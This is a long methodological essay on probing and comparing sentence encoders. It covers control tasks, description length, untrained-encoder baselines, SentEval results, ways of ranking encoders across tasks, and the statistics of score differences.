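Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks. With ELMo's word vectors from below the first layer, a large probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, so the random labels looked easier by accuracy alone. The online code was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

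Description length was also less sensitive to the seed than accuracy was. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48 on ELMo's first layer and 97.31 on its second. With another, it scored 97.38 and 97.48, reversing the order. The code lengths stayed well apart, at about 96 and 115 kilobits.

A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to send the probe's own weights, and training removes units that take more bits to send than they save. For the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 on the real task, but only to 272 and 260 on the control task. The two versions ranked the tasks and layers in much the same way, which is reassuring because they measure effort differently. Both still depend on the dataset, so a code length from 800 sentences can't be compared with one from 100,000.

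### The sentence as an upper limit

A month later, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the usual question about probes is confused. If probing asks how much information an embedding R contains about a property T, they wrote, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the answer, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the embedding. For a balanced two-class task, H(T) is 1 bit.

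The argument then goes as follows:

1. An encoder computes the embedding from the sentence S and nothing else.
2. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information. Therefore I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. If no two sentences have the same embedding, one could in principle recover the sentence from the embedding. Then nothing is lost either, and I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Pimentel and colleagues proved the third step for BERT's whole sequence of token vectors, assuming that every vector is unique. The assumption is mild because two long lists of real numbers are very unlikely to match exactly. BERT therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about English rather than about BERT.

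SentEval tests a single vector per sentence, and the third step doesn't hold for every such vector. It fails for a bag of vectors, which scores at chance on BShift because swapping two words leaves the embedding unchanged. But an average of BERT's vectors will almost always change after a swap, so low accuracy there can only mean that the information is hard to extract.

This argument also implies that researchers should use the best probe they can train, which is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's advice. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between learning the task and finding the information. They also asked "why should we punish memorization?", objecting that memorization is the only way to do well on a control task and is part of knowing a language.

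In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because one could identify a word from its BERT vector and then look up its fastText vector. Yet in the experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, the estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText in six of eleven languages, by up to 4.2% of the total. The probes had too little data to learn the lookup. Pimentel and colleagues sensibly concluded that research should turn to ease of extraction, which they did not try to define.

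I think they are right about information, and that this makes Hewitt and Liang's concern more important. An encrypted letter contains everything the original does but is less useful. Description length is one reasonable measure of this difference in usefulness, because it increases when a probe needs more examples.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed reporting both a probe's accuracy and its simplicity. Choosing probes for accuracy alone brings back the problem that any embedding may be good enough. Choosing them for simplicity alone also fails, because the best input for a very simple probe is often just an arbitrary code for each word.

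Suppose three probes have accuracies of 80%, 85% and 84%, and complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The third is both less accurate and more complex than the second, so there is no reason to choose it. The first two are "Pareto optimal", since neither is both more accurate and simpler than the other. Plotting the optimal probes for each encoder gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes how accurate that encoder's probes are across levels of complexity.

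A probe's complexity has no single definition. One measure is the size of the probe's weight matrix, and another is how well the probe can memorize training data with shuffled labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, the shuffling test would work for whole sentences, because it measures accuracy on the training set and doesn't need labels to carry over to new examples.

The results mostly showed weaknesses in the tasks. On parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and simple word codes beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured from the probe's weight matrix. In English, looking up each word in a table made from the training data gave 86% accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues therefore switched to reconstructing the full grammatical tree of a sentence. On this task, the area under the curve in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led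 in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

Their call for harder tasks applies to parts of SentEval too, such as Tense, where averaged word vectors already do well.

### Classifiers, training sizes and languages

Anyone comparing encoders also needs to know whether their ranking changes with the probe. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested this in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. They compared seven encoders, including averaged word vectors, InferSent and BERT, on nine English tasks, six of them from SentEval. They used four classifiers and six training set sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences.

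Logistic regression and a network with a hidden layer agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79 between their scores for the seven encoders. In the worst pairing of training sizes, the correlation was 0.48. Naive Bayes, which treats the entries of an embedding as independent, had an average correlation of 0.20 with logistic regression. A researcher who chose naive Bayes could easily have ranked a different encoder first.

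To find a "region of stability", Eger and colleagues found the ranking of encoders with the most support across all settings, then scored each setting by how closely its ranking matched that one. With nine tasks, the highest possible score was 9. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences scored highest, at 7.6. Logistic regression with 20,000 scored 7.3, and random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) with 100,000 scored 7.2.

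Across the classifiers, the least stable training sizes were 2,000 and SentEval's default of 100,000. This is partly to be expected, since only the middle sizes have close neighbors on both sides. A different selection of sizes might have favored a different setting. Eger and colleagues warned against mistaking their stable region for a "region of truth". The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only seven encoders.

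They then used logistic regression and, where possible, about 10,000 sentences to test encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For most encoders, scores across the tasks in English had little or no correlation with scores in the other languages. Comparing encoders on one task at a time gave a similar result, and only BShift had positive correlations between all the languages. Results in the three other languages were more similar to each other than to the English results.

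English results thus did not carry over well, but some of the disagreement may have causes other than the languages themselves. The Turkish dataset for one task had only 1,642 sentences, the word-content task used 30 words instead of 1,000, and the InferSent encoders were trained on machine-translated data. An earlier study by Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska, which took its English and Polish sentences from the same parallel texts, found that results in the two languages mostly agreed.

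### How much data a comparison needs

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate how many sentences are needed to tell two setups apart. Their method is to run a small pilot study, measure the difference in accuracy between the setups, and put half that difference into a formula from learning theory that gives the training set size.

The formula uses the number of different classifiers a probe could become, which Zhu and colleagues miscalculated. A logistic regression on BERT has 769 weights, so if each can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible classifiers. Zhu and colleagues multiplied 2³² by 769 instead. For one comparison they recommended 22,263 training sentences, but the correct count would give about eight million. Like many bounds of this kind, this one is far too cautious to be useful.

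Their direct tests don't depend on the formula. They repeatedly drew test sentences from SentEval's probing data and counted how often a significance test detected a difference. That share is called statistical power, and 0.8 is the usual minimum.

- On BShift, they compared BERT with a copy that they had damaged by training it briefly on scrambled text. The gap was usually around 13 points, and 256 test sentences were enough.
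- On Tense, they compared BERT with averaged GloVe vectors. The gap was usually 3 to 5 points. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small, but 4,096 were enough.
- On BShift with BERT, they compared logistic regression with a small hidden layer. The gap was about one point, and even 16,384 test sentences did not reliably reveal it.

SentEval's 10,000 test sentences are therefore enough to detect gaps of several points, but a one-point lead may be due to chance. More test sentences make a comparison more precise, while more training sentences also give the probe more opportunity to learn the task itself. This is why Conneau and colleagues could reasonably want 100,000 training sentences, while Hewitt and Liang got more selective part-of-speech probes by using fewer.

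### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Careful recent studies usually report more than one kind of probe and add a control. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied word embeddings from Llama language models with both linear probes and networks with hidden layers. As controls, they trained probes on random labels and tested words without their sentences to see how much the context contributed. They added both at a reviewer's request, which suggests that such controls are not yet routine.

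*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes on whole label sequences shuffled between inputs, with the same capacity and training budget as the real probes. It uses ten shuffles across three model seeds. When predicting whether a count was odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This rules out the possibility that a probe can predict the answer from position in the sequence alone. The control doesn't measure memorization in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because the shuffled labels follow no rule that a probe could apply to new inputs.

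*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is probably the best example to follow for a sentence-level control. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, their average lead was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

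In SentEval, sentence length could take the place of position. On the Tense task, for example, length is a weak clue to the answer. A researcher could shuffle the tense labels among sentences of equal length and train a second probe on them. That probe could learn how length relates to tense but nothing else about tense, so any advantage in accuracy for the probe trained on the real labels would have to come from something other than length.

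## What an untrained encoder scores

Shuffling labels among sentences of equal length shows how much a probe can learn from length, but not how much of its score is due to the encoder's training. To measure that, a researcher can run the same task on a random encoder, which has the same architecture but keeps its initial random parameters. Suppose a trained encoder scores 80% on a task with two equally common answers. Training is responsible for all 30 points above chance if the random encoder scores 50%, but for only one point if it scores 79%.

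### Untrained encoders on the probing tasks

Conneau and colleagues ran the ten probing tasks on an untrained version of each of their three architectures. The last two columns of the table show how BiLSTM-max's score changed after training on French translation or on entailment.

| Task | BiLSTM-last, untrained | BiLSTM-max, untrained | ConvNet, untrained | BiLSTM-max, change after translation | BiLSTM-max, change after entailment |
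|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 36.7 | 73.3 | 90.3 | +6.8 | −1.6 |
| WC | 43.8 | 88.8 | 17.1 | −30.5 | −1.5 |
| TreeDepth | 28.5 | 46.2 | 30.3 | +5.5 | −4.6 |
| TopConst | 76.3 | 71.8 | 47.5 | +10.1 | −1.3 |
| BShift | 49.8 | 70.6 | 62.0 | +3.1 | −5.5 |
| Tense | 84.9 | 89.2 | 78.2 | +0.3 | −2.5 |
| SubjNum | 84.7 | 85.8 | 72.2 | +4.5 | −5.1 |
| ObjNum | 74.7 | 81.9 | 70.9 | +7.2 | −1.6 |
| SOMO | 51.1 | 73.3 | 61.4 | −0.1 | −11.2 |
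| CoordInv | 64.3 | 68.3 | 59.6 | +7.1 | −1.5 |

Entailment training lowered the encoder's scores on all ten probing tasks. On TopConst, guessing scores 5.0, the untrained encoder scores 71.8, and the entailment-trained encoder scores 70.5. Comparing the trained encoder only with chance would wrongly suggest that entailment training had taught it a lot about sentence structure. Translation training raised the TopConst score to 81.9, but 66.8 of the 76.9 points above chance were there before training.

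"Untrained" is slightly misleading here, because all these encoders receive pretrained fastText vectors as input. The random network on top also adds some information about word order. Suppose each word vector had a single entry, with *dogs* = 0.9, *chase* = 0.2 and *cats* = 0.7, and a toy network added half of its previous state to each new word. "Dogs chase cats" would produce the states 0.9, 0.65 and 1.03, and "Cats chase dogs" would produce 0.7, 0.55 and 1.18. The maximum differs between the two sentences, even though the network is untrained and the weight of one half is arbitrary.

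How much information an untrained encoder preserves depends on its design, so one untrained score can't serve as the baseline for every encoder. The untrained ConvNet, for example, scores 47.5 on TopConst, 20.6 points below averaged word vectors, and training it to translate into French adds 30.1 points.

Entailment training looks much better on the downstream tasks. It raised BiLSTM-max's score on ten of the eleven and left SUBJ unchanged, for an average gain of 4.2 points. Training on French translation raised the average by only 1.1 points and lowered four scores. Training on autoencoding or parsing made the encoder worse than its untrained version on ten of the eleven tasks.

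### Three random encoders

In *No Training Required* (2019), John Wieting and Douwe Kiela, one of SentEval's two designers, studied three kinds of random encoders built on pretrained word vectors. They trained only SentEval's classifier.

The simplest is a random projection. If a word vector e has d entries and the sentence embedding should have D, the encoder draws a D × d matrix W, with every entry chosen uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d. The embedding of a sentence of n words is

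h = pool(We₁, We₂, …, Weₙ),

where "pool" is the pooling rule. A further step can replace negative entries with zero. With d = 2 and D = 3, W might have the rows (0.5, −0.3), (−0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). If the average word vector of a sentence is (0.6, 0.3), mean pooling gives (0.21, −0.30, 0.27), and the further step turns this into (0.21, 0, 0.27). With mean pooling, this encoder still ignores word order.

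The random LSTM is essentially InferSent's network with random parameters. The echo state network, an older design for predicting sequences, is a simpler recurrent network. At word t it computes a candidate state from the new word and the previous state, then mixes it with the previous state:

c = f(W₁eₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b)

hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + αc.

Here f is a function such as tanh, and α controls how quickly the state changes. The random matrix W₂ is scaled so that the influence of early words fades as the sentence goes on.

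Averaged over ten downstream tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best of these random encoders, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. This is good evidence that SkipThought's training did little to improve its scores on these tasks. The 0.4-point gap is too small to conclude that random encoders are better than SkipThought, since using the best of three random designs slightly favours the random side.

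InferSent's lead of 1.7 points is also well below the 4.2 points that entailment training added in the 2018 study. The two figures cover different sets of tasks and use different word vectors, but much of the difference probably comes from the size of the sentence vectors. The 2018 BiLSTMs had 512 units in each direction and so produced vectors with 1,024 entries, while the 2019 random encoders produced vectors with 4,096, the same as InferSent.

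### Why size matters

In *No Training Required*, averaged 300-dimensional GloVe vectors scored 81.5 on TREC. A random projection of the same word vectors to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8, classifying about 36 more of the 500 test questions correctly. InferSent, which also has 4,096 dimensions, scored 88.2 in Conneau and Kiela's table, 6.7 points above the GloVe average and 0.6 below the random projection.

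Wieting and Kiela explained the effect of size with a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Take N points in D dimensions and label each one "yes" or "no". If no special pattern links the points, the number of labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)].

Four points have 16 possible labelings. A flat boundary can separate 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them in two dimensions, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 in three, and all 16 in four. The share is exactly half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and with many points it changes very quickly around that ratio. TREC has about 6,000 training questions, so a linear classifier can separate practically none of their possible labelings with 300 dimensions and practically all of them with 4,096. Real labels are easier to separate than arbitrary ones, and separating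 the training questions does not guarantee good answers on the test questions, but the classifier with 4,096 dimensions is still far more flexible.

The theorem needs a nonlinear step to apply here. If the encoder projects the average x and does nothing else, then a classifier with weights v computes

v · (Wx) = (Wᵀv) · x,

which is a linear classifier on the original 300 entries. The projected points still lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, so no new labeling becomes separable, and any improvement must come from the way the classifier's penalty and training procedure respond to the new entries. Max pooling, or replacing negative entries with zero, breaks this equality. A random projection with such a step is much like a hidden layer that nobody has trained, so it partly upgrades the classifier rather than the embedding.

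Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found the same trend without random projections. They trained word2vec vectors of several sizes, averaged them, and tested the averages on six SentEval tasks. Scores rose with size, but with diminishing gains. Two trained sentence encoders, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (512 dimensions) and Sent2Vec (700), had little or no advantage over averages of the same size.

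A larger sentence vector does not help every encoder on every task. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged BiLSTM-max, its probing scores improved after training on entailment but not after training on French translation.

### What a fair comparison requires

To credit a gain to an encoder's training, a researcher should compare the trained encoder with a random one that has the same architecture, pooling rule, word vectors and sentence vector length. Several random encoders are better than one, since a single one may score well by chance. The classifier and its settings should also be the same for all the encoders.

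Eger and colleagues also recommended comparing encoders at equal sizes and reporting results from at least two classifiers, logistic regression and a network with a hidden layer. They advised testing each encoder with and without normalization. Their normalization gives each entry a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the data, then scales each embedding to length 1. On the STS Benchmark, scored with raw cosines, this raised the correlation for averaged GloVe vectors from 0.41 to 0.62, while InferSent stayed at 0.67. The gap between the best and worst of nine encoders shrank from 29 points to 9. Such a simple adjustment can hardly add information about meaning, so most of the original gap came from the scaling of the entries.

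Testing a claim that a training method teaches an encoder something about language requires comparing embeddings of equal size. For someone choosing an embedding for a product, comparing different sizes is reasonable. They want the best embedding, whether its quality comes from training or from having more dimensions, and a small embedding that does as well as a large one takes less storage space.

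Researchers now apply the same control to transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on pretrained BERT with probes on randomly reinitialized copies, and argues that guessing is the wrong baseline because it "conflates structure computed by the model with structure already present in the input". One experiment on spatial information keeps the model's input embeddings and randomizes the rest of the model 100 times, which gives a distribution of scores for randomized models. In the final layers, the pretrained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the average of that distribution, although the visible improvement was slight.

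Comparing a trained encoder with one that keeps the pretrained word vectors but has all its other weights randomized measures what the model learned about combining words. Randomizing the word vectors as well measures everything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested both variants and found that the metrics did not separate trained models from random ones, although an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such metrics did.

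*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses entirely random weights as a control in a search for individual entries that signal a recognizable concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained and random versions of three language models scored:

| Model | Random | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

The random versions reach between 36% and 52% of the trained models' margin over chance. But the search found almost no usable features in them, and the only candidate, in Mistral, grouped unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The control used one seed per model, so it doesn't show how much the random scores vary between seeds.

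### Gains that the downstream tasks hid

Training an encoder achieves more than one would conclude from the downstream results alone. *No Training Required* also reports results for the probing tasks, where trained encoders did better than random ones on BShift, CoordInv and TopConst, which all depend on word order.

The 2018 results for untrained encoders support this, at least for translation. Training BiLSTM-last on French translation raised its scores on BShift from 49.8 to 62.3, CoordInv from 64.3 to 71.2 and TopConst from 76.3 to 81.6. BiLSTM-max also gained on all three, but the same training lowered its scores on SST-2, SICK-E and both relatedness tasks. The encoders evidently learned something about structure from translation that is of little use for judging film reviews or rating similarity.

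Because simple baselines such as bags of vectors and random projections performed well, Eger and colleagues sensibly asked for harder downstream tasks on which they would be less competitive.

### An unexplained conflict over SOMO

On SOMO, where the probe must detect a replaced noun or verb, the two studies report very different scores for untrained encoders. The untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3 in 2018, while the random LSTM scored 49.7 in 2019, which is no better than guessing. The task has 10,000 test sentences, so sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 23 points.

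Conneau and colleagues were puzzled by how well untrained encoders scored on SOMO, which tests whether a word in the sentence has been replaced. A random network might reveal the positions of words, but the replaced word can be anywhere, so position alone shouldn't help. They suggested that some other bias of the architecture was responsible. Yet 13 of their 16 max-pooled encoders, including both BiLSTMs and ConvNets, scored between 72.4 and 73.6, almost regardless of training. It is odd for such different encoders to score so similarly on a subtle test of meaning. All eight BiLSTM-last encoders scored lower, between 49.6 and 55.6.

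Pooling is a plausible cause, since a random LSTM that averages its states may lose something that the maximum keeps. The type of probe is not the cause, because the untrained BiLSTM-max still scores 73.0 with logistic regression, and the larger size of the 2019 encoder should have raised its score. Neither paper documents a cause. An appendix to *No Training Required* examines padding, pooling and sorting, but only for the downstream tasks.

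Padding could produce a false success on SOMO. An encoder usually processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. InferSent's original code included these zeros when it took the maximum of each entry over the words. If an entry has the values −0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 over three words, its maximum is −0.1, but with padding it becomes 0. A probe could therefore detect a padded sentence because its vector has no negative entries.

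This matters because padding is related to the labels in the copy of SentEval released with *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer*. The probing code sorts sentences by length and then by label before forming batches. For SOMO the labels are "C", presumably for "changed", and "O" for "original", so the intact sentences of each length come last. When a batch contains the end of one length and the start of the next, the padded sentences are mostly intact.

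A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the test sentences were spread evenly over the 24 lengths and each batch had 128 sentences, about 64 intact sentences would receive padding at each of the 23 boundaries between lengths, or 1,472 in all. A probe that labeled these "intact" and everything else "modified" would correctly label those 1,472 and the 5,000 modified sentences, an accuracy of 65%. With batches of 200, it would reach 73%.

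Such a probe would also label far too many sentences as modified. Conneau and colleagues observed this bias when they compared the untrained BiLSTM-max with human judges. The model labeled 83% of the sentences as modified, when only 52% were.

The padding explanation is still a guess. The 2018 experiments may have used different code or batch sizes, and padded sentences would be ten times rarer in the larger training set, which makes the pattern harder to learn. Rerunning the probe on sentences encoded one at a time, without padding, would test it. Until then, padding is one more reason to doubt the max-pooled BiLSTMs' lead over BERT on SOMO. It could also have inflated the max-pooled scores on BShift, where the untrained BiLSTM-max scores 70.6 and BiLSTM-last is at chance.

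## From task scores to a ranking of encoders

To turn a table of scores into a ranking, a researcher has to decide which tasks to include, how to average the scores, how many times to train each encoder, and how large a difference must be to count. If one encoder came first on every task, the choice of tasks and average wouldn't matter.

In 2018, Perone and colleagues found that no encoder was best on every task. Of nine downstream classification tasks, averaged ELMo vectors scored highest on five, while InferSent and the larger version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder scored highest on two each. InferSent was also best at matching captions with images, and Google's encoder had the best or joint-best score on every similarity test except SICK-R. ELMo scored highest on eight of the ten probing tasks. SkipThought was best on CoordInv, and p-mean, which joins several kinds of average into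 one long vector, was best on WC.

Even these counts depend on the setup. Perone and colleagues entered three versions of ELMo, which gave it three chances to win each task. They used a classifier with a hidden layer, but in their appendix, which also reports results for logistic regression, ELMo wins seven of the nine classification tasks with the simpler classifier. It overtakes InferSent on MRPC and Google's encoder on TREC, although the lead on TREC is at most two questions out of 500 with either classifier. On the yearly similarity data, all three versions of ELMo had a lower average correlation (0.59 to 0.60) than plain averaged word2vec vectors (0.62).

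### A worked ranking

Conneau and colleagues published no averages for the probing tasks, so the averages below are new calculations from their scores. They cover five versions of the max-pooled BiLSTM and give every task equal weight. The last two columns include only the tasks selected by two 2026 studies. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* uses four (SentLen, TreeDepth, TopConst and CoordInv), and Cheng and colleagues use five (SentLen, WC, BShift, SOMO and CoordInv).

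| Training | All ten tasks | Without WC | Four tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 74.9 |
| Entailment | 71.3 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| Autoencoder | 71.1 | 77.0 | 72.8 | 66.7 |
| French translation | 76.3 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Parsing | 76.5 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 66.2 |

The parsing encoder ranks first in three columns and last in the fourth, where the untrained encoder ranks first. Neither of the 2026 studies ranks encoders this way, so I am not criticizing their selections. But a researcher who ranked encoders using one of those selections could reach almost any conclusion about parsing.

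Most of the instability comes from WC. WC scores range from 10.3 to 88.8, which can move a ten-task average by 7.9 points. Tense scores range only from 86.4 to 90.9, which can move the average by less than half a point. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on combining benchmark scores, warns more generally that a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean.

Averaged over all ten tasks, the autoencoder scores 3.8 points below the untrained encoder. WC accounts for a 7.1-point deficit, which SentLen reduces by 2.6 points and the other eight tasks together reduce by 0.7. Without WC, the autoencoder moves from last place to third and leads the untrained encoder by 3.7 points, 2.9 of which come from SentLen. The order of these two encoders therefore depends mainly on how much one cares about individual words and sentence length, and hardly at all on grammar.

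### Chance levels and ranks

A plain average also mixes different scales. Chance is 50% on six of the tasks but only 0.5% on WC, so a gain of ten points is a fifth of the available range on BShift and a tenth on WC. One remedy is to rescale each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

The autoencoder's 71.9 on BShift then becomes 43.8, while its 17.5 on WC becomes 17.1. Another option is to rank the encoders on each task, with 1 as the best, and average the ranks. Over all ten tasks, the results are:

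| Training | Mean accuracy | Rescaled mean | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.8 | 3.30 |
| Entailment | 71.3 | 53.3 | 4.60 |
| Autoencoder | 71.1 | 57.1 | 3.00 |
| French translation | 76.3 | 63.8 | 2.25 |
| Parsing | 76.5 | 66.3 | 1.85 |

The autoencoder is fifth by mean accuracy, fourth after rescaling for chance, and third by mean rank. Rescaling doubles the differences on two-class tasks and leaves those on WC almost unchanged, so WC has less influence on the ranking. It also requires the right chance levels, and the published values differ. Conneau and colleagues give 20.0 for SentLen and 0.5 for WC, while Perone and colleagues got 17.1 and 0.1 from random vectors.

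Mean rank ignores the size of a difference. The autoencoder scores 71 points below the untrained encoder on WC, which lowers its rank there by only three places. On SOMO, it leads by 0.1 points and gets full credit for first place. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), a study of image models, includes a sensible correction that groups scores into one-point buckets and treats all models in a bucket as tied.

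When encoders are ordered by their mean rank across tasks, adding other encoders can reverse the order of two whose scores stay the same. If A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third, their mean ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A is ahead. When two more encoders are added that finish below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for a mean of 2.00. B's ranks are still 2, 2 and 1, so its mean stays at 1.67 and it takes the lead.

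Ranks are still popular because researchers can use them to combine accuracies with correlations and other measures. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the Borda count, an election method, with each task treated as a voter. With five encoders, the best on a task gets four points, the second best gets three, and so on. If every encoder is tested on every task, this produces the same order as mean rank. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight procedures based on ranks, and *MMTEB* (2025), the multilingual successor to MTEB, reports averages but uses the Borda count for its ranking.

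On large benchmarks, the choice often matters little. The image study compared the ranking from its plain average with those from several alternatives, and Kendall's correlation was above 0.87 each time. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) tested 93 embedding models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese and found a correlation of 0.91 between the average and the Borda count, so the two agreed on the order of about 95% of pairs.

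For the five BiLSTMs, mean accuracy and mean rank give opposite orders for two of the ten pairs, so their correlation is only 0.6. A large set of models usually includes many that are clearly better or worse than others, and any reasonable method will rank those the same way. The choice of average matters more when a paper compares a few encoders with opposite strengths.

### A recent example

*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, by Vasudevan Nedumpozhimana and John Kelleher, presents an encoder that follows a parse tree to combine words into phrases and phrases into a sentence. The encoder uses a recursive hypernetwork, in which one network adjusts the parameters of another according to the type of phrase. The word vectors come from GloVe, RoBERTa or Llama.

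The main comparison averages seven probing tasks, without BShift, SOMO and WC. The paper does print the WC scores, so one can put that task back, as in the last column:

| Encoder | Seven tasks | WC | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder with RoBERTa | 81.9 | 40.9 | 76.8 |
| New encoder with Llama | 81.3 | 25.4 | 74.3 |
| New encoder with GloVe | 80.9 | 44.4 | 76.3 |
| SBERT-WK, built from BERT's vectors | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
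| SkipThought | 77.4 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| InferSent | 76.3 | 89.7 | 78.0 |

All three versions of the new encoder lead when scored over seven tasks but trail when WC is added as the eighth. Even then, the RoBERTa version beats SBERT-WK on six of the eight tasks, so counting task wins would favour it. With WC included, the new encoder also still beats simple averages of the same word vectors, by 9.1 points with GloVe, 2.5 with RoBERTa and 0.7 with Llama. It is therefore much safer to claim that the encoder improves on averaging than that it beats earlier encoders.

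Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher call WC an outlier for two reasons. Recent language models do worse on it than older encoders and simple word counts, and its 1,000 classes give the probe many more parameters, which makes overfitting more likely. The first reason is weak, because a task on which newer models do badly may measure information that those models lose. The second has some merit, but Conneau and colleagues had already dealt with the large number of classes by using logistic regression for WC. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used a hidden layer of 100 units for every task, so changing the probe would have been better than dropping the task.

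They did run BShift and SOMO, whose altered sentences can mislead the parser, but they give no figures and acknowledge only that the results were "not good". Excluding the two tasks makes sense for studying how the encoder handles well-formed sentences. In a general ranking, excluding them is too generous to the encoder, since users' sentences can also contain errors.

### Choices that come before the average

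Normalizing the embeddings can change a ranking even when the tasks and the method of averaging scores stay the same. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger and colleagues compared raw cosine similarities on the STS Benchmark before and after normalization. Google's encoder led before normalization with a correlation of 0.70, ahead of Sent2Vec at 0.67. Afterwards, Sent2Vec led by 0.71 to 0.70. Averaged 800-dimensional word2vec vectors rose from 0.56 to 0.67 and matched InferSent, which had been 0.11 ahead before normalization.

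The gains from normalization were often much smaller when SentEval trained a model on the embeddings, but some encoders still changed rank. Choosing normalization separately for each encoder and task, as Eger and colleagues advise, seems fair as long as the researcher chooses on validation data and tries the same options for every encoder.

Many newer embedding models take a written instruction along with the text, so evaluators must also choose the instructions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six models with varied instructions and found that each could reach or come close to first place when it had its best instruction and the others had their worst. This comparison is extreme, but it shows how much a leaderboard could be distorted if some models' instructions were chosen more carefully than others'.

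### What counts as a difference

A test set is a sample, so a score would change somewhat with other sentences. For an accuracy p on n independent sentences, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 10,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 50%, 0.4 at 80% and 0.3 at 90%. About 95% of such samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value. In Perone and colleagues' main results, averaged word2vec vectors scored 40.9 on BShift, which is 18 standard errors below chance. With logistic regression, they scored 50.4. The choice of sentences cannot explain the score of 40.9, so something probably went wrong in that run.

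When two encoders are tested on the same sentences, the gap between their accuracies depends only on the sentences that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, on a test of 10,000 sentences, only A is right on 600 and only B is right on 500. A leads by one point, and the standard error of the lead is about √1,100 / 10,000, or 0.33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With counts of 1,550 and 1,450, the lead would still be one point, but its standard error would be 0.55 points and chance would be quite plausible. Readers can't tell from published accuracies which case applies, so researchers should release the individual predictions.

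Training adds variation that this calculation leaves out. A different seed gives the encoder different initial parameters, and the trained encoder may then score differently on the same sentences. Suppose five runs of one method score 72.0, 74.5, 73.1, 75.6 and 72.8, for a mean of 73.6 and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A rival method that scores 75.0 in its only run might be better, or that run might have had a favorable seed. A larger test set can't show which, so the researcher has to train encoders with both methods several times.

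Eger and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Reimers and Gurevych that single scores are not enough to compare methods whose training involves chance. The 2018 probing table gives only one score per encoder, so it doesn't show how much the score from a second run might differ. This matters a great deal for a claim that one training method is better than another, but less for choosing between two encoders to download, since those are already trained and fixed.

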